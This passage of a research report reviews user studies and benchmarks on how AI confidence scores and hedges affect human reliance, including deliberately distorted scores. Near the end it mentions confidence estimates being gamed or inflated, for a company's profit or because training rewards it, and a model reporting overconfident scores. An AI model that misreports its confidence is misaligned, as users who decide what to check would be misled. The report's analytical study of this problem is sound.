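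However, no participant used a chatbot whose wording followed its confidence. The researchers assigned the phrases regardless of the model's confidence and afterwards kept only the judgments where the two matched. They also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the ECE was 0.203 and the AUC 0.649, so the gain was a little over half of that in the table. Another experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, had similar results.

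Asking a model to sound unsure can also change its answer. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together then have the same velocity. When the researchers asked it for a very short explanation of why it was not sure, the explanation ended by naming a different option as correct. A product that adds hedges in this way would need to check that the answer stays the same.

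On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's. Although matched wording improved their judgments, it did not make these answers more accurate. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%. They lacked the complementary skill discussed earlier, so knowing that an answer was doubtful did not help them find a better one.

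These models date from 2022 (GPT-3.5), 2023 (PaLM2) and 2024 (the small GPT-4o), so the gaps may be a different size today. But some newer models still seldom express doubt. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 had to identify puzzle pieces from a person's often ambiguous descriptions. When working from images of the pieces, they asked for clarification after 3.5%, 16.7% and 6.2% of instructions respectively, and used general hedges less than 1% of the time.

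### Scores for answers, reasoning steps and words

Neither a hedge at the start of an answer nor a single score shows which part of the answer is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detail helps. Their 192 participants each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not easily answer. None worked in medicine, and nearly all had at least a bachelor's degree. Everyone saw the same text for the model's answers, four right and four wrong, which the small GPT-4o model had written in advance.

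The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 48. One group saw no uncertainty information. Each of the others saw one of the displays described earlier: a bar for the whole answer, a diagram that scored each argument, or red shading on individual words. Everyone could follow links or search the web before answering. The table shows how often participants' final answers matched the AI's.

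| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Difference in points | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 | 64.6% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 | 64.8% |

These figures are estimates from statistical models, and they vary slightly between analyses in the paper. For example, in another analysis, the group with no display agreed with wrong answers an estimated 47.2% of the time.

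Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% without a display. Agreement rose by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers, so participants' losses on the wrong answers offset their gains on the right ones. None of the displays significantly changed final accuracy. The group shown a score for the whole answer had the lowest accuracy, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

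Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the red marks made answers more convincing because word-level marks provide local reassurance. This could happen because most words in a fluent answer are highly probable, so most of the text stays unmarked and readers may assume the system has approved it. A false claim in predictable words would also stay unmarked. The increase in agreement was modest, though, and the study compared about a dozen outcomes, so the result needs to be replicated.

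By contrast, participants who saw the diagram of reasoning steps searched the web on 24.7% of questions, versus 34.2% for the group with no display, and clicked fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues warn that people may treat such a display as a substitute for checking. One participant said they did not check because the AI had summarized all the key information.

The diagram seems to have reduced searches mainly when the AI's answer was already right, where a search takes time and finds no error. People who saw the diagram searched on 33.9% of questions when the AI was wrong and 15.7% when it was right. The group with no display searched on 34.2% of questions overall, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. Final accuracy was almost the same in both groups. According to the decision theory above, an accurate risk estimate should reduce searches in this way.

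This reading is tentative because the paper does not report that people with the diagram searched significantly more selectively than people without one, and the diagram did not significantly reduce the time they took. The figures for link clicks also conflict. In one analysis, the group with the diagram clicked links on 31.8% of questions, but in another, they did so on 11.8% of questions with right answers and 20.4% of those with wrong ones.

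The study also cannot show that the level of detail caused these differences. The word shading used token probabilities, while the bar and the diagram used the model's stated confidence. The diagram also included arguments for and against the answer that the other groups did not see, and people may have checked less because of those arguments rather than the scores on them.

The displays had no significant effect on participants' confidence in the AI's answers, which averaged between 3.44 and 3.62 on a five-point scale in all four groups. But participants' confidence in their own final answers fell from 4.25 with no display to 4.09 with the bar and 3.96 with the diagram. Some loss of confidence was probably justified, since they got only about two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions right.

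Accuracy may have failed to improve for several reasons. The researchers deliberately left the estimates uncorrected, as a current product might, and such estimates often overstate the chance that a wrong answer is right. Checking was also difficult. One participant reported verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right. The decision theory assumed at first that a check finds every error, which was clearly untrue here. Many people who saw no display also distrusted the AI enough to look things up, so adding a display could help less.

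Participants liked the bar and the diagram but disagreed about the word shading. Some used it to find passages worth checking, and others called it "visual noise".

### Choosing what to highlight

The problem with word-level marks may be that they highlight the wrong words. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues compared two kinds of highlighting in AI-written code. One marked code to which the model had assigned a low probability, and the other marked code a programmer was likely to edit. Programmers benefited only from the second kind.

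The difference makes sense because improbable code is often fine. A model may divide its probability among several good names for a variable, so whichever it picks looks doubtful even though nobody needs to change it. Predicting which code will be edited comes closer to what the programmer wants to know, but to do this the tool's developer needs records of how people have changed similar code.

Highlighting seems to work better when the doubtful item is a single fact. Sofia Spatharioti and co-workers highlighted doubtful facts in answers from an AI search tool, which helped people who were comparing products notice errors and make more accurate decisions. A wrong measurement is easy to check once someone suspects it, but a medical answer may be wrong because of faulty reasoning even when every fact in it is true.

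### Selective doubt and general doubt

A display that makes people reject more wrong answers may also make them reject more right ones, so the important measure is the difference between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. In the medical study, no display increased that difference significantly.

Poelitz and colleagues ran an experiment with a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and the AI, GPT-4.1, picks one of 24 and places it. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which the person could not see what the AI had placed. After each of the AI's messages, the participants said whether they would go ahead, undo the move, ask the AI to explain or give a clearer instruction. The AI had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time.

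Five groups of 41 to 43 people saw the same moves with different information. The first group saw the AI's original message, which often just repeated the instruction. The second also saw an exact description of the piece the AI had placed. The third and fourth saw this description with hedges added to some moves. In the third group, the hedges were based on the correct answers and appeared only on wrong moves, covering about half of the wrong moves. In the fourth, they appeared wherever the AI's stated beliefs were spread widely over the pieces, a method a real product could use. The fifth group saw the original message and the board itself.

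| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| With a description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, hedges from the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

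With hedges only on wrong moves, people accepted far fewer wrong moves and nearly as many right ones. They did about as well as people who could see the board. With hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty, acceptance fell by about 18 points for right moves and 7 for wrong moves, compared with the description alone. Neither fall was statistically significant, but people were clearly less selective than with hedges only on wrong moves.

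People responded to a hedge in much the same way whether the move was right or wrong, by accepting the move less often. When the AI's own uncertainty triggered the hedge, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% for wrong moves and from 87% to 49% for right moves, although the second comparison involved only 13 moves. Hedges could therefore make people more selective only if they appeared mainly on wrong moves.

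The AI's uncertainty was a poor guide to which placements were wrong. Of the 42 moves it flagged, 69% were wrong, but about 64% of all moves were wrong, so flagging moves at random would have worked almost as well. This was partly because the AI could be confident when it was wrong. In a separate test, adding pieces that resembled the right one raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the AI's stated uncertainty. It tended to place most of its confidence in one of the similar pieces instead of dividing it among them.

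Well-placed hedges may also have helped people reject wrong moves that had no hedge. People who saw these hedges accepted 37% of such moves, compared with 51% among people who saw only the descriptions. Seeing some hedges may have led them to read every description more carefully. With poorly placed hedges, acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose from 56% to 62%. The increase is small, but it is what one would expect if people took the absence of a hedge as a sign of safety.

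General doubt can do more harm when the AI is more reliable. If accepting a right move and stopping a wrong one both count as good decisions, the acceptance rates in the table imply that people made good decisions on about 56% of moves with the description alone, 54% with the AI's own hedges and 67% with hedges only on wrong moves. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people's acceptance rates for right and wrong moves had stayed the same, these figures would have been 75%, 59% and 73%.

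The participants were judging recordings, so their choices had no consequences and they never saw what happened next. Live users might respond to a misplaced hedge by asking a question, which would take a little time without keeping them from the right move. The experiment also tested only one short hedge in one kind of task.

### Evidence beside the answer

The description of the piece cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and left acceptance of right moves almost unchanged, even though it contained no estimate of uncertainty. The participants knew which piece the person had asked for, so they could compare an exact description with the instruction. This suggests that a display can sometimes help more by making an answer easier to check than by showing how likely it is to be wrong.

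In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims. Each verdict came with a percentage for the system's certainty and two evidence documents that participants could click to open. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of the uncertainty, such as a conflict between the two documents. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

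Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, whether its certainty was high or low, and whether or not there was an explanation. They did so even though Warren and colleagues had designed the task to draw attention to the AI. In a pilot study, people had concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict, so the researchers changed the question and added the time limit.

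People with explanations used the evidence less often, though they returned to it when an explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. Similarly, people in the medical study searched less when they saw the diagram of arguments, and the similarity supports the idea that the arguments, not the scores, caused that drop. Participants who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the evidence. Everyone in this study saw a certainty score, so it cannot show whether the score had any effect.

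The effort of checking probably mattered. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people had to follow links to outside pages to see the evidence, and they opened at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time. Putting the documents beside the answer makes checking quicker, so it becomes worthwhile at a lower level of risk. The patient is more likely to read the relevant line of the medicine's leaflet if the chatbot displays it than if she has to find the leaflet herself.

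The trivia players in Gor and colleagues' study also made little use of confidence scores. Each team gave its own answer before seeing the answers of its two AI systems. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. The team had already chosen nitrogen, the correct answer, and kept it.

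One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted why teams revised their answers. Confidence scores were the reason in 2.2% of cases, and those choices were right 52.3% of the time. Choices based on the players' own knowledge were right 92.4% of the time. The scores were a poor way to choose between systems because different developers had built the systems, so 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another.

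Agreement between AI answers was the most common reason, in 54.8% of cases. Agreement is often a good sign, but it can also keep people from correcting a mistake. Teams that started with a wrong answer failed to adopt an available correct one in 3.9% of cases overall, but in 64.5% of cases when one of the AI systems agreed with their wrong answer.

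## Experiments with misleading estimates, and whether people learn to correct them

In the experiments described so far, misleading scores were mostly unintended errors from the model. Other researchers have distorted scores on purpose to measure the harm and see whether users notice. If users soon learn that "90%" on a certain chatbot means 70%, the developer could leave the error alone, but otherwise the developer has to correct the score before anyone sees it.

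### A ten-point error

Two online experiments with 126 people each tested a fairly small distortion of an AI's confidence scores. Participants said whether a photograph came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, both before and after seeing the AI's answer and confidence score. The AI got 70% of the photographs right in every group, but its displayed confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Individual scores varied by up to 15 points around these averages. Participants practiced on 10 photographs and then judged 30 more without learning which answers were right.

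In the first experiment, advice with calibrated scores raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points. The gain was 7.2 points with overconfident scores and 6.5 with underconfident ones. The AI's answers were equally good in all three groups, so a ten-point error in the average score reduced the benefit of the advice by about 40%. Overconfident scores led people to accept more wrong advice, and underconfident scores led them to reject more correct advice.

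Rechkemmer and Yin found that higher scores hardly changed people's choices. Their result may differ from that of the first photograph experiment because their participants also knew the AI's past accuracy, while people in the photograph experiment had only the score and their own opinion of each picture.

People got about 65% of the photographs right working alone and about 72% with distorted scores, slightly above the AI's own 70%. They did worse with distorted scores than with accurate ones, but neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's answers without scores, so it is unclear whether distorted scores were worse than none.

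Few participants noticed the distortion. After the practice round, they had to describe the AI as underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only about a quarter of those who had seen distorted scores chose the right description, less than the third expected from guessing. People seem to assume by default that a score is accurate.

They also had little evidence against it. Nobody told them which practice answers were right, so they could only compare the AI's answers with their own. Even if they had been told, ten photographs would have been too few. An AI that is right 80% of the time will get seven or fewer out of ten right about 32% of the time, so seven right answers would not have shown that the AI was overconfident. Telling 70% from 80% takes about 110 answers with known outcomes, if one accepts a 5% chance of wrongly calling a well-calibrated AI overconfident and a 20% chance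 of failing to detect an overconfident one.

### Telling people that the score is wrong

In the second experiment, a page before the practice round told participants whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and they had to confirm that they understood. They also learned after each practice photograph whether their final answer was right, and at the end how accurate they and the AI had been. About three quarters of those with distorted scores now described their AI correctly, while the rest got it wrong despite having been told.

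Better detection did not lead to better decisions. The table gives the results for the 30 photographs that followed.

| Scores in the second experiment | Switched to wrong advice | Did not switch to correct advice | Accuracy gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 |
| Overconfident | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 |
| Underconfident | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 |

The figures for correct advice may be less alarming than they look, because they seem to include photographs on which the participant already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. If participants' first answers were right about 65% of the time, then when they disagreed with correct advice, they rejected it in about 22% of cases with calibrated scores and about 44% with overconfident scores. The rate for overconfident scores in the first experiment works out at about 23%, so warning people about an overconfident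 AI roughly doubled how often they rejected its correct advice.

The warning reduced overreliance on the overconfident AI, probably by about 12 points, judging from the reported significance test. The extra rejections offset most of that benefit, and the accuracy gain did not differ significantly from the 7.2 points in the first experiment. The comparison is between two separately recruited groups, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than a comparison within one experiment.

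People who learned that the scores were distorted also lost trust in the AI's answers, although the answers were no less accurate. Users of the underconfident AI had reason to follow it more after reading that it was right more often than its scores indicated, but they followed it no more than people who had not read this. The researchers suggest that people judge an AI as they would a person, seeing overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill.

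The wording of the warning may have contributed. It illustrated overconfidence with an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the real gap was 10. Someone who took the example literally would have lowered the scores by twice as much as they should have. A statement such as "subtract ten points from every score" might have worked better, although a developer who knew the size of the gap could correct the scores before displaying them.

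### Labels that match or miss

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The study gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered, saw a scripted AI's suggestion labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. In an earlier pilot study, people working without the AI answered about 26% correctly.

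The advice raised accuracy by 20 points when the label was what the researchers call calibrated, but by only 2 points when it was miscalibrated. Most of the loss seems to have come from people rejecting good advice. With miscalibrated labels, participants who started with a wrong answer kept it much more often than they switched to the AI's right one, whereas with calibrated labels they switched more often than not. Miscalibrated labels also increased overreliance, but people who started with the right answer still kept it more often than they gave it up for a wrong suggestion.

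The 18-point difference overstates what a developer could gain by calibrating a score, because Fregosi and colleagues used an unusual definition of "calibrated". They counted a label as calibrated if it matched the outcome of that one puzzle, with "high" on a right answer or "low" on a wrong one. By the usual definition, if a calibrated "high" label means a 90% chance of being right, one in ten answers with that label will be wrong, and Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those as miscalibrated. Avoiding such cases would require knowing in advance which answers were wrong.

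The experiment is better read as a comparison between cases where the label matched the outcome and cases where it didn't. In a rough calculation that assumes people respond to each label as they did here, a display whose labels match the outcome 80% of the time would give a gain of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 2 = 16.4 points, and one whose labels match half the time would give 11 points. The study's labels matched in eight of the 15 cases marked high or low, about what one would expect by chance.

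Every participant saw every kind of label, so nobody worked with an AI whose labels were consistently accurate or consistently misleading. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same label on each, so the result would have been affected if the puzzles with mismatched labels were harder or had less convincing wrong answers. As in the photograph experiments, everyone saw some kind of confidence display, so the gains can't be compared with those from advice alone.

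Participants' opinions hardly reflected the difference in results. On a four-point scale, they rated the AI's usefulness at 2.21 when the label matched and 2.09 when it did not. The gap between high and low confidence labels was about five times as large, with ratings of 2.48 and 1.87. A developer who relied on user ratings would therefore get little warning of a misleading display.

### Learning from outcomes

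The photograph experiments gave people at most ten practice cases. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can correct a distorted confidence score if they find out each time whether the AI was right. Their 200 participants watched an animation of colored dots for one second, then saw which color the AI had picked as the more numerous and its confidence score. They had to say whether the AI was correct. There were equally many dots of each color, so the score was the only useful information. Participants did this 50 times, learning the outcome immediately and earning a cent for each correct judgment.

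Each person saw one of four kinds of score. Using any of them, an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. The kinds differed in which scores went with right answers.

| Scores | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Correct judgments, first 10 | Correct judgments, last 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
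| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with overconfident and underconfident scores as with standard ones. They accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers at first, but only 19% in the last ten trials. They had learned how high a score should be before they accepted an answer. Under the decision theory, users should make this adjustment when the display is unreliable but still informative.

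Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a short equation. Let c be the displayed confidence and v the chance that the user privately gives the AI of being right. Then

ln[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × ln[c / (1 − c)].

The expression on each side converts a probability into log-odds, which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. Here b is the user's trust in the AI whatever the score, and w is how strongly she responds to the score. With b = 0 and w = 1, she takes every score at face value. On average, participants started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they gave the AI a 65% chance of being right when it showed 50%, and an 89% chance when it showed 90%.

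After each outcome, the user compares it with what she expected. With g = 1 for a right answer and g = 0 for a wrong one, the surprise is g − v, and she updates both numbers in proportion to it:

new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + β × (g − v) × ln[c / (1 − c)]

The learning rates α and β differ between people and between right and wrong answers. The update is a Rescorla–Wagner rule, named after a theory of how animals learn to expect a reward. In the overconfident condition, the rates after a wrong answer were about 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity to the score. If an average new participant sees a wrong answer marked 90%, her surprise is −0.89, b falls to 0.19 and w falls to 0.59. The next time she sees 90%, she gives the AI an 82% chance of being right, down from 89%. If she sees 50%, she gives it a 55% chance, down from 65%.

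After 50 such answers, the average values were about −1.9 for b and 2.8 for w. People at first took a score of 60% to mean a 71% chance of being right, but now took it to mean about 32%. That was low enough for them to call the answer wrong, but still far above the true chance of about 1%.

An incomplete correction is good enough when users only have to choose between "correct" and "wrong", because that choice depends only on whether the probability is above or below 50%. It may not be enough when mistakes have serious consequences. When the displayed estimate was 80%, the same average learner would put the risk of error at 12%, although it was really about 5%. A user who should check whenever the risk exceeds 8.3%, as in the earlier example, would keep checking answers that she could accept.

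### When high confidence means an error

The reversed scores were much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers classed people as non-learners if they judged no more than 60% of the last 20 answers correctly. 44% of participants with reversed scores were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions.

Both the successful learners and the non-learners started out believing that higher scores were better. By the end, the non-learners' average w was 0.01, so they had stopped responding to the score, while the learners' was −2.15, so they treated high confidence as a warning. After a wrong answer, the learners revised their belief about the scores at a rate of 0.50 and the non-learners at 0.015. The two groups did not differ significantly in how fast they adjusted their general trust.

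A product's scores are unlikely to be reversed on every question, but they could be reversed on one topic and work normally elsewhere, because a model can be most confident where it repeats a popular misconception. If the patient's chatbot had this fault on questions about grapefruit, she would have to notice the pattern from a handful of questions mixed in with many others, which is harder than the task that 44% of these participants failed.

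The easier conditions were unusually favorable. The AI was wrong half the time, and participants learned the correct answer within seconds. The scores separated right from wrong answers far better than the language-model scores described earlier. Participants also had no opinion of their own to defend, because the dots gave them no basis for one. The experiment shows that people can recalibrate a score, but it is weaker evidence about whether they will do so in ordinary use.

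### After a run of confident mistakes

Users who have learned to read a score may still act on it too cautiously. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game to follow trust over time. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and a confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned whether they were correct. The questions had fictional premises because participants in an earlier trial had looked up the answers to real ones.

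One group saw informative scores throughout. A second group saw informative scores for the first ten questions, then five wrong answers with scores between 70% and 100%, then informative scores for the remaining 45 questions. Bets averaged about 7 cents in the first group and 5 cents in the second. The first group judged the AI's answers correctly 89% of the time, compared with 78% for the second. After question 15, the first group earned 5.2 cents per question and the second earned 4.0 cents.

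Underconfidence damaged trust less. People who instead saw five right answers with scores between 10% and 40% reduced their bets by less, although they still earned only 4.2 cents per question.

Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident mistakes.

| Confident mistakes | Cents earned per question afterwards | Average bet on the last 20 questions, in cents | Correct judgments on the last 20 |
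|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 92% |
| 1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 88% |
| 3 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 82% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 90% |
| 7 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 86% |
| 9 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 84% |

A single mistake made no statistically significant difference to the bets. After five mistakes, people eventually judged the AI's answers almost as well as those who had seen no mistakes, but they still bet 1.5 cents less.

Distrust also spread from one subject to another. When the confident mistakes were only in mathematics or only in trivia, participants lowered their bets on both, by an estimated 0.94 cents on the affected kind of question and 0.53 cents on the other. Users of a general-purpose chatbot that is badly overconfident about medicine might therefore also trust its cooking advice less.

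The lower bets may not have been a mistake. The game's normal scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than calibrated scores usually do. Every answer marked above 55% was right and every answer marked below 45% was wrong, so anyone who followed the score could judge about 91% of the answers correctly. Participants then saw five wrong answers marked 70% or more, which had never happened before. They could not know that the fault was over, so betting less was a reasonable precaution. It lost them money only because the researchers had designed the fault to end.

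The damage lasted for the rest of the session, but sessions took under seven minutes on average. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that people use many real systems in bursts, and that a gap of days might weaken their feelings, whether positive or negative.

### Why rare harm is hard to learn from

All these experiments gave participants many errors to learn from. In the dot task, participants saw about 25 wrong answers within nine minutes. If an AI agent's actions cause harm 1% of the time, its user would have to approve about 2,500 actions to see 25 harmful ones.

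Suppose a display puts the risk of each action at 0.1% when it is really 1%, a tenfold error. If actions are independent, the chance that 100 approvals in a row pass without harm is

(1 − 0.01)^100 = 0.366,

or about 37%. Had the display been accurate, the chance would have been about 90%.

| Approvals | Chance of no harm if the risk is 0.1% | Chance of no harm if the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% |
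| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 300 | 74% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% |

A clean record of 100 approvals is thus only 2.5 times as likely with the accurate display as with the misleading one. A user who began by thinking the two equally likely should now be just 71% confident that the display is accurate. She would need about 300 harmless approvals to make a true risk of 1% implausible.

The error leads to worse decisions even before anything goes wrong. If, as before, a check takes 1 minute and an uncaught dangerous action loses her 500 minutes, she should check when the risk exceeds 0.2%. The display shows 0.1%, so she accepts actions she should check, because their true risk is 1%. Over 100 actions, accepting everything loses her 500 minutes on average, while checking everything would take 100 minutes if the checks caught every dangerous action. Yet more than a third of users in her position would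 lose nothing in their first 100 approvals and would have good reason to be pleased with the display.

Bad luck can similarly make users distrust an accurate display. At a true risk of 0.1%, about one user in ten will experience at least one harm in 100 approvals. If those users react as people did to confident mistakes in the betting game, they may stop acting on the display. Among 1,000 users of each display, around 95 would have reason to doubt the accurate one, while around 366 would have no reason to doubt the misleading one.

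In Li and Steyvers' learning rule, too, a harmless outcome always raises basic trust a little, so until the first harm occurs, trust rises the same way whether the true risk is 0.1% or 1%. Some harm is also hard to see, such as when a command exposes a password but looks harmless for months. If a user notices only half of the harmful outcomes, her chance of seeing no harm in 100 approvals at a true risk of 1% rises from 37% to 61%.

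Someone who can pool the records of many users could notice the error much more easily. Over 100,000 approvals, the displayed estimates would imply about 100 harmful outcomes, but about 1,000 would occur. A company that runs the agent could spot this gap quickly, provided its users report harm and it has no interest in overlooking the result.

### The case for inflating a score

Overconfident scores made decisions worse in the photograph experiments, but they improved decisions in experiments from 2022, a finding that helped prompt Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's theory of alignment. The 2022 researchers first used thousands of interactions to train a model of how people take AI advice. They then used this model to work out how to change the AI's displayed confidence so that people's final answers would improve. The altered scores made the AI appear more confident than it was. In tests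 with hundreds of people on four tasks involving images, text and tables, these scores improved people's final predictions. The researchers report that this can happen even when the original scores are well calibrated.

Inflating the AI's displayed chance of being right can improve decisions if people give good advice too little weight. For example, suppose a user gets 60% of certain questions right, the AI gets 80% right, and she follows the AI only when it displays at least 85%. She scores 60% if the AI displays its true accuracy, because she keeps her own answers, but 80% if it displays 90%, because she follows it. Nizri and colleagues' adjustment for the way people perceive probabilities rests on a similar idea.

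In the photograph experiments, by contrast, the researchers raised the average score by ten points without first working out how people would respond. The participants were also nearly as accurate as the AI, so they had less to gain from following it more often. An inflated score helps users who reject too much good advice but hurts those who already accept too much bad advice, and a product with many users will have both kinds.

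The 2022 experiments measured success by combining the accuracy of a person's final prediction with her confidence in it. A person who kept the right answer and became more confident in it therefore counted as improving, even though her decision was the same. The task also didn't include checking. A user who can look up an answer needs to know when the risk is high enough to justify checking, and displaying inflated confidence hides this, as in the earlier example of the display that always showed 95%.

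Inflating the scores may also stop working over time. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that the 2022 experiments did not examine how repeated exposure to distorted scores affects people, so they see no contradiction with their own results. Participants in the dot task learned to discount overconfident scores within 50 answers. Users who get feedback that good would probably learn to correct for the inflation, and some might also come to distrust the AI's answers. If feedback is poor, the effect of the inflation would last, along with any mistakes it caused.

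### Understating confidence to teach people

A preprint dated November 2026, *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, offers another argument for showing a distorted score. Its result comes from a preregistered experiment with 300 people, in which the score was distorted in the opposite direction, towards too little confidence.

Participants judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They saw the true answer after each of 100 judgments, then an AI's prediction after each of another 100, knowing that the AI was right about 94% of the time. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. Another saw corrected probabilities, mostly below 10% or above 90%, and a third saw only "blast" or "non-blast". Finally, participants judged 180 images without help.

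Only the people who had seen the cautious probabilities had become better calibrated by the final round. Their calibration error, a squared measure on which zero is perfect, fell from 0.063 to about 0.041, while the error in the other two groups barely changed. The researchers also fitted a log-odds curve, like the one in the dot task, to people's own judgments. On that curve, a judgment by the cautious-probability group that a cell was 90% likely to be a blast corresponded to an actual blast rate of about 68% before they saw the AI's probabilities and about 77% afterwards.

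They had learned to be less extreme, but not which cells were hard to judge. All three groups became slightly more accurate, by 3 to 4 points, with no clear difference between them. After an exploratory analysis corrected everyone's judgments for their general overconfidence, there was little left that people could have learned from the cautious scores. This fits the shift in self-confidence reported in *As Confidence Aligns*. Overconfident beginners had moved closer to a cautious AI's level of confidence, and so closer to the level their skill justified. The same display might worsen the calibration of a beginner who is already underconfident.

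The experiment measured people's judgments in the same session after the AI was removed. It did not test whether cautious scores help people decide while the AI is present, and the 2022 results suggest that more extreme scores work better for that. A developer may therefore have to choose between helping users with the current answer and teaching them to judge the next one alone. The researchers do not think this justifies secretly misreporting a model's confidence. They recommend keeping the calibrated probability available and telling users when a second number has been altered to teach them.

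## Tests of how estimates are inflated, manipulated and audited

The researchers in those experiments knew how far off a score was because they had chosen or measured the distortion. A product's developer has to find the error first, and the right remedy depends on its cause. The cause may be honest error, where the method that produces the estimate misjudges how reliable an answer is. The estimate may also be gamed, meaning that someone distorts it for their own benefit or a training process rewards the distortion. Or an outsider may have tampered with it.

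Any of these causes can put "90%" beside an answer that has only a 70% chance of being right. If the error is unintentional and consistent, the developer can correct it by relabeling the scores. Relabeling fails against an outsider who picks which scores to distort, and a company that profits from an inflated score has little reason to correct it.

### How far stated confidence misses

The best models released between mid-2025 and early 2026 state confidence percentages that are off by about 7 points on average. The table gives some results from *ConfidenceBench* (2026). The last column, calculated for this report, gives the Brier score each model would have received if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Lower is better in the last three columns.

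| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard setting | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

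The first three models did much better than a constant, so their confidence contained useful information about individual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than a constant, so a developer who didn't recalibrate its scores could have replaced them all with "69%" and lost nothing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite belongs to the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro but was off by 34 points, so newer models are not necessarily well calibrated. A human tester had the lowest calibration error.

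A later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did worse on a different test. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested how AI agents answer questions when the evidence is plainly available and when it is buried. With plain evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in 123 answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% were correct. Almost all its answers fell in this range, so the score could do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave a wider range of confidence scores. It was close to calibrated with plain evidence and mildly overconfident with buried evidence.

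An error this large would change whether a user should check the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores imply a risk of 1.5%, well below the earlier checking threshold of 8.3%, so a user who believed them would accept all 123 answers without checking. At 60 minutes per uncaught error, she would lose 1,260 minutes to the 21 wrong answers. Checking all 123 for 5 minutes each would have taken 615 minutes.

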